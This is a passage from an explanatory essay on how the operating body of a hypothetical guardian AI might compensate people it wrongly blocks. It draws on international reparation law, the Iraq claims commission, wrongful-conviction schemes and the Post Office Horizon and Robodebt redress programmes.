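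To recover for damage to reputation, the owner would need to show that the accusation had changed how people behaved, for example with a letter from a bank that closed the laboratory's account. The European awards suggest a modest sum. Safa Nicu's €50,000 award works out to about €39 for each day between its listing and the annulment, or about €3,500 for the owner's 90 days. But a daily rate makes little sense here, because a public accusation of making weapons probably does much of its damage on the first day.

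Small awards would also encourage the operating body to be less careful. If each mistaken closure cost it $50,000 instead of $400,000, a body that cared only about costs would close a laboratory when the chance of an attack was as low as one in 20,000, rather than one in 2,500, and so would close many more innocent ones.

A reasonable mistake is not a serious breach, so the owner would normally receive nothing for one, however good the accounts were. But the operating body would have to show a court the evidence that justified the closure. The Council lost against Safa Nicu because it could not support its accusation, and an operating body that refused to reveal why the guardian suspected the laboratory might lose in the same way. It would then have to compensate the owner, even if the guardian had done nothing wrong. That seems fair, because keeping the guardian's methods secret protects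 everyone, and without compensation the owner alone would bear the cost of that secrecy.

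## What states owe for wrongful acts

An EU institution pays for a wrongful listing only if its breach was serious, but the general rule between states is that a state must make good all the injury it causes by breaking an international obligation. However, victims of wars and unlawful arrests have received much less than they asked for, usually because they could not prove their losses or because nobody could make the wrongdoer pay.

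### The rule of full reparation

In 1922 Poland seized a German-owned nitrate factory at Chorzów in Upper Silesia, a region the two countries had just divided. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's World Court, found that the seizure broke a treaty protecting German companies there. In 1928 the court ruled that Poland had to undo the effects of its breach as completely as it could and bring about the situation that would probably have existed otherwise, according to the text on the legal database Trans-Lex. Poland therefore had to return the factory or, if that was impossible, pay what it would have been worth.

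The judges wanted breaking the law to cost a government more than obeying it, because otherwise the government would have no financial reason to obey. Suppose a factory was worth $10 million when the government took it and $15 million by the time of the judgment. A government that took it lawfully would owe $10 million plus interest. One that took it unlawfully must return the factory or pay $15 million, and make up any other loss. Germany and Poland settled before experts had finished valuing the real factory, so the judges never had to decide how much was owed.

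The rule has long held a central place in international law, as Torres (2021) notes in *Revisiting the Chorzów Factory Standard of Reparation*. The International Law Commission built its 2001 articles on state responsibility around it. Article 31 requires full reparation, and the articles that follow put the three forms in order:

1. **Restitution** comes first, unless it is materially impossible or would burden the state out of all proportion to the benefit.
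2. **Compensation** comes next, for damage that someone can value in money. It includes lost profits, but only those the victim can establish.
3. **Satisfaction** comes last. It must not be out of proportion to the injury or humiliate the state that gives it.

The parallel articles for international organizations repeat these rules, so they would also apply to a guardian AI's operating body.

The articles contain no general requirement of carelessness, so whether it matters depends on the obligation that the state broke. If a guardian's treaty allowed it to close only laboratories that were actually making weapons, closing a vaccine laboratory would break the treaty even if the evidence against it looked strong, and the owner could claim full reparation. If the treaty instead allowed closures on reasonable suspicion, a reasonable mistake would not break it, and the owner could claim nothing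 under this rule. A few words in the treaty about when the guardian may act would therefore settle most innocent owners' claims, even if its negotiators were not thinking about compensation.

The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts with commentaries* (2001) acknowledge that states can owe money for lawful acts too, but leave such payments to other rules. A treaty that permits reasonable mistakes would therefore need a separate clause requiring compensation for them.

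### What one man's detention was worth

Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman, had lived in Congo for 32 years and was trying to collect large debts owed to his companies. In 1995 and 1996, the Congolese authorities detained him for a total of 72 days and then expelled him. Guinea took his case to the International Court of Justice in 1998. In *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo* (2012), the court awarded $95,000 of the roughly $11.6 million Guinea had asked for.

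Of the $95,000, $85,000 was for distress and loss of reputation. The judges had no formula for this, so they chose a sum they thought fair. They considered how long Diallo had been detained and that nobody had mistreated him there, and they found that the arbitrariness of his detention and expulsion made the injury worse. The sum equals about $1,180 for each day of detention, but a daily rate is misleading because the money also covered the expulsion.

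The other $10,000 was for personal belongings. Guinea couldn't prove what Diallo had lost, but the judges accepted that he must have lost something. They were much stricter about his lost earnings, which Guinea valued at almost $6.5 million. According to the International Court of Justice's overview of the case, they awarded nothing for these because Guinea failed to prove that he had lost any. The EU's courts also awarded the Iranian company Safa Nicu nothing for lost business because it couldn't prove the loss.

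Congo owed the $95,000 to Guinea. Only states can bring cases before the World Court, so a government has to adopt its citizen's claim as its own, a practice called diplomatic protection. The judges said they intended the money to repair Diallo's injury, but they did not order Guinea to give it to him. The International Law Commission recommends that governments pass such money on, though it has not made this a duty.

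The laboratory's owner would face the same risks. A government might decline to take up the case, or drop it in return for something it wanted more, such as a seat on the operating body's council. Guinea also could not claim for the losses of Diallo's two companies, because the companies were Congolese. If a foreigner owned the vaccine laboratory through a local company, most of the $400,000 would likewise be the company's loss. Only the local government could claim it, and that government might have asked the guardian to close the laboratory.

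### A single sum for a war

Ugandan troops fought in Congo between 1998 and 2003 and occupied its northeastern region of Ituri. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held Uganda responsible for killings, torture, plunder and the destruction of villages. Congo eventually asked for $13.4 billion, according to CounterVortex's report *ICJ*. In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2022), the court ordered Uganda to pay $325 million, about 2.4 percent of what Congo had asked for. The Independent's *ICJ orders Uganda to pay $325 million in DRC case* breaks this down into $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for property and $60 million for natural resources.

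Congo had very little evidence about individual victims, because two decades had passed and families in a burned village rarely have death certificates or receipts. The judges decided that in exceptional cases they could award a "global sum" for a whole type of harm without proof of each loss, as long as the sum fell within the range that the evidence indicated. They rejected Congo's figure of 180,000 deaths and, relying on United Nations reports and experts they had appointed, estimated that Uganda owed reparation for between 10,000 and 15,000. In Ituri, which Uganda had occupied, they also required Uganda to prove that it was not to blame for a particular injury.

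The judges did not explain how they got from these findings to $225 million. If the whole sum had been for deaths, it would come to between $15,000 and $22,500 per death, but it also had to cover injuries, rape, child soldiers and people driven from their homes. The Lieber Institute's *The ICJ's Armed Activities Reparations Judgment* identifies new questions here about evidence and the proper role of judges. A court that picks a number from a wide range without explaining its choice is acting much like a negotiator.

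The judges were right to award something, because awarding nothing would have rewarded Uganda for a war that destroyed the evidence. But they could have stated the assumptions behind their estimate. If they had written, for example, that they assumed 12,500 deaths at $10,000 each, both governments would have known that $100 million was left for everyone else and could have disputed either number. A tribunal judging a guardian AI would have less excuse for giving only a total, because the guardian would have detailed records of whom it stopped and for how long.

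Uganda had to pay $65 million every September from 2022 to 2026, with 6 percent annual interest on any late instalment. The judges were satisfied that this was "within the capacity of Uganda to pay," according to The Star's *World Court orders Uganda to pay $325 million DR Congo reparations* (2022). Uganda reportedly paid the first instalment on time, and the last fell due on 1 September 2026. As in Diallo's case, the money was for the government. In *International Court of Justice Ruling in the DRC v. Uganda Case*, the human rights group Avocats Sans Frontières called on the authorities to focus on the victims when carrying out the award.

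### Iraq's 2.7 million claims

The United Nations Compensation Commission handled far more victims after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. The UN Security Council declared in 1991 that Iraq was liable for any direct loss, and Iraq accepted this, so the Commission did not need to hold trials about who was at fault. It worked as a claims office, with panels of experts who checked whether the claimant had suffered the loss, whether the invasion had directly caused it, and how much it was worth.

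Much of what follows comes from *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council* (Gaffey, 2022). Michael Gaffey was the last president of the United Nations Compensation Commission's governing council, which had the same member countries as the Security Council. The figures in the table are from the Commission's own accounts.

| Claims | Amount claimed | Amount awarded | Share awarded |
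|---|---|---|---|
| People forced to leave Iraq or Kuwait | $3.5 billion | $3.1 billion | 91% |
| Serious injury, or injury or death of a close relative | $20.1 million | $13.4 million | 67% |
| Individuals' losses up to $100,000 | $11.5 billion | $5.2 billion | 45% |
| Individuals' losses above $100,000 | $16.5 billion | $3.3 billion | 20% |
| Companies | $78.7 billion | $26.3 billion | 33% |
| Export guarantees and insurance | $6.1 billion | $0.3 billion | 5% |
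| Governments and international organizations | $236.1 billion | $14.1 billion | 6% |
| **Total** | **$352.5 billion** | **$52.4 billion** | **15%** |

People who had fled received a fixed $2,500, or $5,000 for a family. They had to show little more than when they had left. Computers compared the claims with other records, and staff examined samples, according to *Claims Against Iraq (Category "A" Claims)* (2021). Because the sum was fixed, claimants had no reason to exaggerate, which helps explain why they received such a large share of what they asked for.

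Each serious injury or death also carried a fixed payment of $2,500, up to $10,000 per family. This is very little for a death, but people with larger losses could treat it as a first payment and claim the rest separately. There were fewer than 6,000 of these claims, so experts could read most of them individually.

The United Nations Compensation Commission could not review 1.7 million claims of up to $100,000 one by one. Its *Report and recommendations made by the Panel of Commissioners* (1996) used statistical sampling for claims of mental pain and anguish, and statistical models for some other losses. Sampling works like an opinion poll. If staff read 400 randomly chosen claims out of 40,000 and find 70 percent sound, the share for all 40,000 is probably within about 4.5 percentage points of that. The panel can then settle the whole group without opening every file. The total is fairly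 accurate, but some people with strong claims get too little and some with weak claims get too much.

The Commission also asked for less paperwork for small claims. People who left Kuwait in a hurry were unlikely to have kept receipts for their furniture, and demanding them could have cost more than the furniture was worth. Companies and governments, which had larger claims and better records, had to provide much more evidence.

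Nearly everyone had to claim through a government, but UN agencies could file for people whom no government would help. The Commission later accepted 31,868 claims of $2,500 each from stateless people in Kuwait. A guardian's treaty would need a similar route for a laboratory owner whose own government had supported the closure.

### Paying from the wrongdoer's oil

The money came from a levy on Iraq's oil exports, at first 30 percent of the proceeds. The Security Council cut the rate to 25 percent in 2000 to leave more for Iraqi civilians, and to 5 percent in 2003. Iraq paid nothing for three years from the start of 2015 while it fought Islamic State, then resumed payments at rates that rose from 0.5 to 3 percent. The last payment, of $629 million, came in January 2022.

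A levy on revenue has an advantage over fixed instalments because payments fall automatically when the wrongdoer has less money. But ordinary Iraqis had not chosen the invasion, and they lived under severe sanctions during the 1990s. Taking 30 percent of their country's main income for compensation is hard to defend, especially because most of the money went to companies and governments.

The Commission did at least pay individuals first. Every successful claimant in the three most urgent groups received up to $2,500 before anyone else was paid. It had paid the injury claims in full by the end of 1996 and nearly all the other small claims by September 2000. The largest creditor was not paid in full until 2022.

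Payment "in full" was also less than the Chorzów rule would require, because the Commission decided in 2005 not to pay interest. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, $1 million paid after 20 years buys what $554,000 would have bought at the start. The governing council cited a shortage of funds and the time it would take to calculate interest for everyone.

The levy worked because the Security Council controlled Iraq's oil exports. Ukraine's supporters have no such power over Russia, which can veto any Security Council decision against it. They have had to build a compensation system by treaty and look for the money separately.

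The system is meant to have three parts: a register that collects claims, a commission that decides them and a fund that pays them. Only the register exists. It had received 195,000 claims by 30 September 2026 and recorded about 65,000 of them, according to the Council of Europe's *Register of Damage for Ukraine now fully open for compensation claims* (2026). Before the commission can start work, the treaty creating it needs 25 ratifications and enough funding. By 1 October, 40 countries and the EU had signed the treaty, but only nine countries and the EU had ratified it, according to ZMINA's *Agreement on Compensation Commission for Ukraine ratified by only 10* (2026). Germany's parliament approved it later that month, according to Ukrinform's *Бундестаг схвалив участь Німеччини в Міжнародній компенсаційній комісії для України* (2026).

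Nobody has settled where the fund's money will come from. h.ua's *Зеленський і Берсе обговорили запуск Спеціального трибуналу* (2026) reports that on 28 November President Zelensky and the head of the Council of Europe discussed financing it mainly at Russia's expense. The obvious source is the Russian central bank's money that Western governments froze in 2022, about €210 billion of it in the EU. Supporters of using it argue that Russia plainly owes far more than that and refuses to pay. Opponents reply that international law protects a central bank's assets from seizure. They add that states may pressure a wrongdoer only through steps that are as reversible as possible, such as freezing money, and that spending it can't be undone. Belgium, where most of the money is held, feared that it would have to repay Russia if a court agreed with the opponents. In December 2025 EU leaders avoided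 the question by borrowing €90 billion for Ukraine instead.

Both sides have a point, but the delay is hurting the victims. ZMINA quotes an official who warned that people will not trust the system more until they see a first real payment. People with small claims against Iraq also had to wait for money, but a levy funded their compensation and they knew they would be paid first.

### If a guardian wrongly blocked a whole country

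A guardian AI could cause losses on this scale without using weapons. Suppose it mistakes a country's nuclear fuel plant for a weapons plant and shuts down all the country's reactors for a year. The reactors would have produced 100 million megawatt-hours, and buying that electricity elsewhere costs the country an extra $60 per megawatt-hour, or $6 billion in total.

Restitution would be fairly simple, since the guardian could let the reactors restart. The $6 billion would also be fairly easy to prove, because electricity has a market price. The Iraq commission made 67 awards totaling $21.5 billion to oil companies, so experts can value lost energy production on this scale. They would have more trouble with a factory that closed during a power cut and never reopened. Its owners would have to show that the guardian directly caused the closure and that the factory was not already failing.

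A research programme would be much harder to value. If the guardian stopped a country's work on fusion power for two years and a rival finished first, letting the work resume would not restore the country's lead. A country has no accounts for a discovery it never made, so a court as strict as the one in Diallo's case might award nothing for lost profits. A court could award compensation for the lost chance of finishing first, but the amount would depend heavily on the estimated odds. If the prize was worth $50 billion, a 10 percent chance would be worth $5 billion and a 2 percent chance $1 billion. Restitution in kind might be more accurate, since a superintelligence could perhaps do the two years of missing research in a few days. However, this would give a machine built only to prevent harm a second, much broader job.

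The operating body might also be unable to pay the bill. Suppose its budget is $2 billion a year and it copies Iraq's levy by setting aside 10 percent, or $200 million, for compensation. At 3 percent interest on the $6 billion debt, $180 million of the first year's levy would go to interest, and repayment would take about 78 years.

Critics of full reparation have long worried about cases like this. The Commission's commentary on article 34, in ILSA's copy, mentions their fear of "disproportionate and even crippling requirements". It answers that each form of reparation has its own limit, and that compensation never exceeds the damage. Those limits would not help a body that owed three times its annual budget. A poor country has a good case for easier terms or even a smaller sum, because the people who pay may be worse off than those who receive the money.

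That argument doesn't work for a guardian that protects the whole world. $6 billion divided among eight billion people is 75 cents each. The operating body's budget might be small, but its members could easily afford the debt, so the treaty should make them cover it. The treaty should also excuse the injured country from contributing. Otherwise, a country that pays 5 percent of the budget would finance $300 million of its own compensation.

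The country would also need somewhere to bring its claim. The World Court hears only cases between states, so the country could not sue the operating body there, and the treaty would have to name another tribunal. The treaty could also require the government to use the compensation to pay people injured in the power cuts before covering its own budget shortfall, as the Iraq commission did.

### The laboratory under full reparation

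If the guardian closed the laboratory without checking the register as required, it broke its own rules, and the operating body should owe full reparation. The owner would get the laboratory back, $400,000 for the earnings and samples, and a formal declaration of innocence. The employee would get $120,000 and a further sum for pain. The payments would total at least $520,000, compared with no more than $180,000 under the UN's rules for ordinary carelessness.

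The owner would still have to prove the lost earnings. Diallo had no records and recovered nothing for lost earnings, so a laboratory with poor accounts could fail to recover most of the $300,000. The owner could also claim compensation for distress and damage to reputation. At Diallo's daily rate, 90 days would come to about $106,000, but Diallo was held in a cell, which is much more serious than losing access to a laboratory. The owner's reputation may have suffered more, though, because the owner was publicly accused of making weapons of mass destruction and Diallo was not.

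Article 39 allows a tribunal to reduce the award if the victim's carelessness contributed to the injury. It might do so if the owner had forgotten to renew the laboratory's entry in the register. It should not do so merely because the owner bought equipment that a weapons maker would also buy, since vaccine research requires that equipment.

If the guardian made a reasonable mistake, compensation would depend on whether the treaty forbade closing any innocent laboratory or only closing one without good grounds. If the guardian was right about the owner, the employee would get nothing under this rule unless the guardian used more force than it needed, because a justified raid otherwise breaks no obligation.

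How soon victims are paid would matter almost as much as the amount. Guinea waited more than 13 years for the judgment on Diallo's compensation. At 4 percent simple interest, a 13-year delay would add about $270,000 to the $520,000. Without interest, the victims would in effect be lending the operating body their compensation for free. Even with interest, the employee could not wait that long, because the medical bills are due now. The treaty could require the body to pay a fixed $10,000 within a month of any serious injury and deduct it from the final award, as the Iraq commission did with its first $2,500.

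## Wrongful convictions and the Post Office computer errors

A criminal court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person, much as a guardian AI could make a reasonable mistake. International law requires states to compensate some of these people, but in England they must prove their innocence to an extremely high standard, and few succeed. British sub-postmasters, who run local post offices, were convicted because of faulty accounting software. They did much better because Parliament cleared them as a group and the government offered them fixed sums.

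### What a wrongly convicted person must prove

Article 14(6) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, requires compensation when a new fact "shows conclusively that there has been a miscarriage of justice." The claimant must have been punished under a final conviction, and a court must have later reversed the conviction or the government pardoned the claimant. The claimant must also not be to blame for the fact emerging late, but does not have to show that the police or the judge was careless.

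The laboratory's owner couldn't use this article, because a guardian closes buildings without convicting anyone. Another article of the covenant gives a right to compensation for unlawful arrest, but an arrest on good evidence is usually lawful even if the suspect is innocent.

The covenant does not define a miscarriage of justice. In 2011 nine judges of the UK Supreme Court considered four possible meanings:

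1. New evidence clearly shows that the person is innocent.
2. New evidence undermines the prosecution's case so badly that no conviction could possibly rest on it.
3. A reasonable jury that heard the new evidence might or might not have convicted.
4. Something went seriously wrong in the investigation or the trial.

Five judges held that the government must pay in cases 1 and 2, while the other four would have paid only for clear innocence. Lord Brown, one of the four, admitted that his rule would exclude a few innocent people, but he thought this better than paying a considerable number of guilty ones. Parliament took his side in 2014, and claimants in England and Wales now get compensation only if the new fact shows beyond reasonable doubt that they did not commit the offence.

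Victor Nealon and Sam Hallam both failed this test. A jury convicted Nealon of attempted rape in 1997, mainly because witnesses identified him, and he served more than 17 years. Later analysis found an unknown man's DNA on the victim's clothes. Hallam served over seven years for murder before new evidence cast doubt on the two eyewitnesses against him. The Court of Appeal quashed both convictions as unsafe, but the government refused to pay either man. In its letters to them, it said that both were still presumed innocent.

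The two men argued that the test violated this presumption, but the European Court of Human Rights rejected their argument by twelve votes to five in *Case of Nealon and Hallam v. the United Kingdom* (2024). The majority reasoned that failing to prove innocence beyond reasonable doubt is very different from being found guilty. A state may therefore refuse to pay someone as long as it doesn't suggest that the person committed the crime. *A Constitutional Clash Averted* (Graham, 2024) points out that the decision also avoided a quarrel with British courts, which had been very hostile to the European court's earlier judgments on the subject.

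The five dissenting judges replied that the test treats claimants as guilty unless they prove their innocence. They called it "virtually insurmountable," because the government had granted only 13 of 346 applications between 2017 and 2022. They also thought the polite wording of the refusal letters made no difference, since the test itself caused the harm.

The majority's logic is sound, but it does little to justify the English scheme. Nealon had been proved neither guilty nor innocent. Prosecutors chose not to retry him, partly because he had already spent so long in prison, so he never had a trial at which the DNA could clear him. The majority said that its job was not to decide what a state morally owes people like him.

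The dissenting judges' figure makes the test look harder than it is, because officials reject most applications before they consider the evidence. Between April 2016 and March 2026 the government received 766 applications and granted 48, or about 6 percent, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Miscarriages of Justice Application Service Claims Management Information*. Of the 58 applications that officials rejected before considering the evidence in the last of those years, 22 came from people who had no conviction or whose conviction still stood. Of the applications they decided after a full assessment, officials granted 48 and refused 111, a success rate of about 30 percent, although many people who expect to fail the test may never apply.

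Thirteen of the 58 applicants were rejected early because they had won their appeals within the normal time limit, and the scheme covers only late appeals. This is unfair in a different way, because someone who clears their name quickly may still have spent months in prison.

Successful claimants have not received much either. The 38 people paid since 2016 shared £2.6 million, an average of about £69,000. The government had awarded more than £7 million every year from 1999/2000 to 2006/07, according to figures in the Law Commission's *Criminal Appeals* (2025). Most of the fall in awards came before the 2014 test, so the test cannot be the main cause.

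Parliament has also capped the payments. The government raised the caps by 30 percent in October 2025, to £1.3 million for people who spent at least ten years in prison and £650,000 for everyone else. Andrew Malkinson, who spent 17 years in prison for a rape he did not commit, called the increase "insulting," as BBC News reported in *Higher cap for payouts to wrongly jailed is insulting, says Malkinson*. Spread over 17 years, the higher cap comes to about £76,000 a year, which has to cover both lost earnings and lost freedom.

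The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, has provisionally proposed an easier test, under which claimants would have to show only that they were more likely innocent than guilty. It points out that English law never asks a defendant to prove anything beyond reasonable doubt, and that most people who sue for compensation need to show only that their claim is probably true. Hallam might pass such a test, but Nealon's case would depend on how much weight officials gave to the unknown man's DNA.

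### Germany's daily rate

Germany compensates people for lawful detention if they are later acquitted, without making them prove their innocence. It currently pays €75 for each day or part of a day in custody, plus any financial loss, according to *Kost und Logis frei* (2025), a paper by the German judges' association Neue Richter*innenvereinigung. People who served a sentence that a court later overturned can claim on the same terms. At this rate, Hallam would receive about €208,000 for his time in prison and Nealon about €473,000, plus any lost earnings.

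The scheme's main exception excludes people who caused their own arrest deliberately or through gross negligence, for example by making a false confession to protect a friend. A court may also refuse to pay someone who hid evidence that would have cleared them. These exceptions concern the claimant's behaviour, so a court can apply them without deciding whether an acquitted person was really guilty.

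In July 2026 the German justice minister proposed raising the rate to €100 a day. The draft law would pay €150 a day from the 183rd day, according to the German Federal Bar (Bundesrechtsanwaltskammer) in *Stellungnahme Nr. 54/2026* (2026). Someone held for a year would then receive €45,650 instead of €27,375. The higher rate for long stays makes sense, because someone held for a year may lose the job and home that they would usually keep after a week.

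Paying more people need not be very expensive. The Neue Osnabrücker Zeitung's survey *Millionen Euro an Haftentschädigung seit 2019* (2026) counted at least 2,618 people whom German states had wrongly detained. Many states had no data, so the true number must be higher. But even if all 2,618 had spent 100 days in custody, their daily payments would have totalled less than €20 million.

German law also compensates suspects for searches, the seizure of property and provisional bans on working in an occupation. What happened to the vaccine laboratory is much closer to these than to prison. For a 90-day closure that turned out to be mistaken, the owner could claim the $400,000 in lost earnings and samples, even if the guardian had excellent reasons for its suspicion, but not the daily rate, which is only for people in custody. The employee would have to rely on some other law, because this one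 doesn't compensate bystanders.

### Proving what someone would have done

Proving innocence is harder for the victim of a preventive block than for a convicted person. A crime that has happened leaves evidence. DNA can point to a different attacker, or a train ticket can show that the accused was in another city. But if the guardian stops someone before they act, there is no crime scene or other culprit to find, so the claimant has to show what they would have done next.

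The vaccine laboratory's owner can come close to proving innocence, because inspectors found vaccine in the freezers. But an official who applied the English test strictly could reply that the owner might have planned to start on a weapon the following month. A student who bought a chemical used in both explosives and fertilizer has a harder case. The student says it was for a garden, but there is no garden yet, and no document could prove that the student would never have made a bomb. A person who thought about an attack and then privately dropped the idea has even less evidence to offer.

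A Canadian case suggests that it is unlawful to demand proof that nobody can supply. A court had quashed a man's conviction after the victim became unsure who had attacked her. Canada refused to compensate him because he had not proved his innocence, but it had no procedure for proving it. The United Nations Human Rights Committee found in 2010 that Canada had violated his rights. The finding concerned a gap in procedure that Canada could fill. No procedure would help the student, so demanding proof from the student is even less reasonable.

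The guardian's own records might help, however. If it stopped the student because it estimated a 1 percent chance of an attack, then by that estimate the student was 99 percent likely to be harmless, which is far more than the Law Commission's test would require. The treaty that sets up the operating body should therefore require that body to disclose the estimate to the tribunal. Of every hundred people blocked at this estimate, one would be a real plotter, who could also win compensation unless the body found more evidence against that person after the block. That seems acceptable if the other ninety-nine are compensated.

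### Who should have to prove what

The treaty could require the claimant to prove innocence, as England does. It could instead require the operating body to pay unless it proves the claimant's guilt. A third option, close to the German approach, is to require the body to pay automatically once it withdraws a block.

Suppose the guardian stops 1,000 people over suspicious purchases, of whom 900 are innocent and 100 are plotters. Of the innocent people, 200 can prove their innocence. The body can prove the guilt of 60 plotters. It eventually withdraws its blocks on 850 of the innocent people and, by mistake, on 30 of the plotters.

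| Rule | Innocent people paid | Innocent people unpaid | Plotters paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claimant must prove innocence | 200 | 700 | 0 |
| The body must prove guilt | 900 | 0 | 40 |
| The body pays when it withdraws a block | 850 | 50 | 30 |

Lord Brown's reason for requiring proof of innocence is much weaker for people stopped by a guardian AI. He was thinking of people whom a jury had convicted beyond reasonable doubt, and many of those who later win an appeal may well be guilty. A guardian acts on far less evidence because waiting for more could allow a catastrophe, so most of the people it stops will be innocent. In this example, requiring proof of innocence keeps the body from paying 40 plotters but leaves 700 innocent people with nothing.

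Paying a plotter could be dangerous as well as unfair, since the money might finance another attempt. The body could reduce this risk in doubtful cases by paying the claimant's rent and suppliers directly, or by paying in instalments. A guardian that can watch for weapons work could presumably also see how the claimant spends the money.

A less obvious drawback of making the body prove guilt is that a tribunal's refusal to pay the student would be an official finding that the student was a would-be bomber. England's refusal to pay Hallam means only that he has not proved his case. A finding of guilt could ruin the student's life, so the tribunal would need to hold something like a proper trial. The body would then have to reveal its evidence, and might often prefer to pay.

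Paying on withdrawal needs no trial and is the fastest of these rules. But it would give the body a reason never to withdraw a block, or to replace it with a permanent minor restriction so it could say the case was still open. The treaty could prevent this by making every block expire after a month unless the body persuades a tribunal to renew it. The body would then pay automatically when a block ended, and would have to prove guilt only if it wanted to refuse payment. Under this arrangement, the laboratory's owner would have received compensation as soon as the inspectors opened the freezers.

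### How Parliament cleared the sub-postmasters

In 1999, the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. Its errors made money appear to be missing from branches when it was not. The Post Office made sub-postmasters cover these shortfalls from their own savings and prosecuted hundreds of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Like people whom a guardian AI has stopped, many were accused of something that never happened. They could not identify the real thief because there was no thief, and English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise.

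In 2019 a High Court judge found that Horizon's bugs could cause false shortfalls. Courts then began to quash convictions one at a time, but this was slow, and many people never appealed. Some had died, and others wanted nothing more to do with the courts. In May 2024 Parliament passed an act that quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland all at once, without anyone having to apply or prove anything. It covered people who had worked in a branch that used Horizon and had been convicted of certain offences between certain dates.

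The Law Commission calls the act exceptional and says speed was a significant reason for it. The objection is that Parliament overruled the courts without looking at the evidence, and probably cleared a few people who had stolen money. The government responded by making everyone who claimed compensation sign a statement that they had not committed the offence. Anyone who lied could be prosecuted for fraud. This is a sensible way to treat a group of people when most of them are innocent but can't prove it, and an operating body could use it for people like the student.

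The case of Derek Ridgewell shows what happens without such a group remedy. Ridgewell, a British Transport Police officer, framed innocent men in the 1970s, many of them from ethnic minorities. He went to prison in 1980 for stealing mail, but the authorities did not review his other cases. One of his victims, Stephen Simmons, learned about Ridgewell's crimes by chance in 2013. Simmons's conviction reached the Court of Appeal in 2018, and the convictions of other victims followed. Two of those victims had died by the time the courts cleared them, in 2023 or later.

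The Law Commission now sees a strong argument for having the official body that investigates miscarriages of justice review such cases together. A guardian's operating body would need the same duty. If engineers found a flaw that made the guardian mistake vaccine work for weapons work, the operating body should search its records for every closure the flaw affected, lift those still in force and contact the owners. This should be much easier than reviewing 50-year-old police files, as long as the body has kept its records.

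### Fixed offers and individual assessment

The government also simplified compensation by offering fixed sums. Sub-postmasters with a quashed conviction can take £600,000, and most others whom Horizon harmed can take £75,000. Both groups can instead ask for an individual assessment of their losses, which may lead to a larger payment.

By 31 July 2026 the schemes had paid £1.666 billion to more than 13,300 people, according to the UK government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). The largest is the Horizon Shortfall Scheme, for sub-postmasters who lost money but were mostly never convicted. More than 9,300 people in that scheme had taken the fixed sum, which cost about £704 million in total.

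People with bigger losses chose differently. A separate scheme covers 492 members of the group that sued the Post Office in the High Court and who had no convictions. Only 158 of them took the fixed offer of £75,000. The scheme has paid £235 million, so those of the other 334 who have been paid must have received at least about £670,000 each on average. The best argument for giving people a choice is that a single compulsory sum would have overpaid some claimants and paid others a small fraction of what they had lost.

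Letting claimants choose between a fixed sum and an individual assessment makes the scheme more expensive, because people with small losses take the fixed sum and people with large losses ask for an assessment. Suppose half the claimants lost £20,000 and half lost £400,000. If every claim were assessed accurately, compensation would average £210,000 per claimant. With a fixed offer of £75,000, the average rises to £237,500. In return for the extra money, claims are settled faster and less is spent on lawyers.

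Fixed sums can save substantial legal costs. The UK government's *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026) records that the government and the Post Office had spent £126.1 million on legal costs to run the schemes by the end of June 2026, not counting the claimants' own lawyers. These costs equalled 9 percent of the compensation in the Shortfall Scheme, where most people took fixed sums, and 26 percent in an older scheme for overturned convictions. The older scheme had fewer and more complicated claims, so fixed sums can explain only part of the difference.

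Claimants' own legal costs can take most of a settlement. When the Post Office settled the High Court case in 2019, it paid £57.75 million to 555 people, but about £46 million went to their lawyers and the investors who financed the lawsuit. That left around £21,000 each, so the government later had to set up another compensation scheme for them.

The payments were also very late. The UK government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 March 2025* (2025) puts the total paid by that date at £892 million. So almost half the money paid by July 2026 had arrived more than five years after the High Court found Horizon unreliable. Even then, 1,326 claims in the Shortfall Scheme were still waiting for an assessment. The government aims to make most first offers within 40 working days of receiving a complete claim, but collecting the 20-year-old accounts needed to complete one can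 take much longer.

Many victims also came forward late. The Shortfall Scheme received 2,417 eligible claims by March 2021 and 12,192 afterwards. Enforcing its original deadline would have shut out five of every six claimants. A television drama about the scandal in January 2024 persuaded many people to claim, and the £75,000 offer that followed probably persuaded many more. This is strong evidence against short deadlines such as the UN's six months, at least when victims may not know that a machine's error harmed them.

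Because the government introduced the fixed offer of £75,000 late, people who had already settled for less would have been worse off than people who had waited. The government therefore topped up their payments, which has cost about £120 million. An operating body could avoid this expense and the resentment by announcing its fixed offer at the start and promising to apply any later increase to everyone.

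Taxpayers have borne nearly all of the cost so far. A senior Fujitsu executive told Parliament in January 2024 that the company had a moral obligation to contribute, but it wanted to wait for a public inquiry to end before settling an amount. The government paid the sub-postmasters without waiting for Fujitsu's share to be settled. The UN also acknowledged a moral responsibility to cholera victims in Haiti, but no government was willing to do the same for them.

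### Flat payments in Australia and the Netherlands

Two other governments have had to compensate large numbers of people for false accusations about money. Australia's automated Robodebt system checked welfare payments by spreading people's yearly income evenly across the year, which made people with irregular work appear to owe money that they did not. The government cancelled or refunded the debts and agreed in 2020 to pay 112 million Australian dollars in compensation to roughly 400,000 people, or about $280 each before legal costs. People who had paid more or waited longer for a refund received larger shares, so the payment was closer to interest on a loan than to compensation for fear and distress.

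A public inquiry later revealed how much officials had known about the system being unlawful, and victims reopened the settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million, plus up to $60 million to administer the payments. The low first settlement did not save the government money, because it was reached before the victims had the facts.

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit cheats and demanded large repayments. In December 2020, the government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000, however small their loss, and parents who had lost more could apply for the rest. About 70,000 people came forward. Officials had to examine every file to find out who had been wronged, and parents with large losses waited years for an individual assessment. The government later added payments for the parents'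 children and former partners.

The Dutch sum was meant to be quick, but it settled only how much to pay, and most of the work was in deciding whom to pay. The British act settled in a single day which convicted sub-postmasters were innocent, but not how much to pay them. A guardian's operating body should find both tasks easier than these governments did, because it would know whom the guardian had blocked. It could send an offer to everyone whose block it withdrew, without waiting for a claim.

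### Should the laboratory's owner take a fixed offer?

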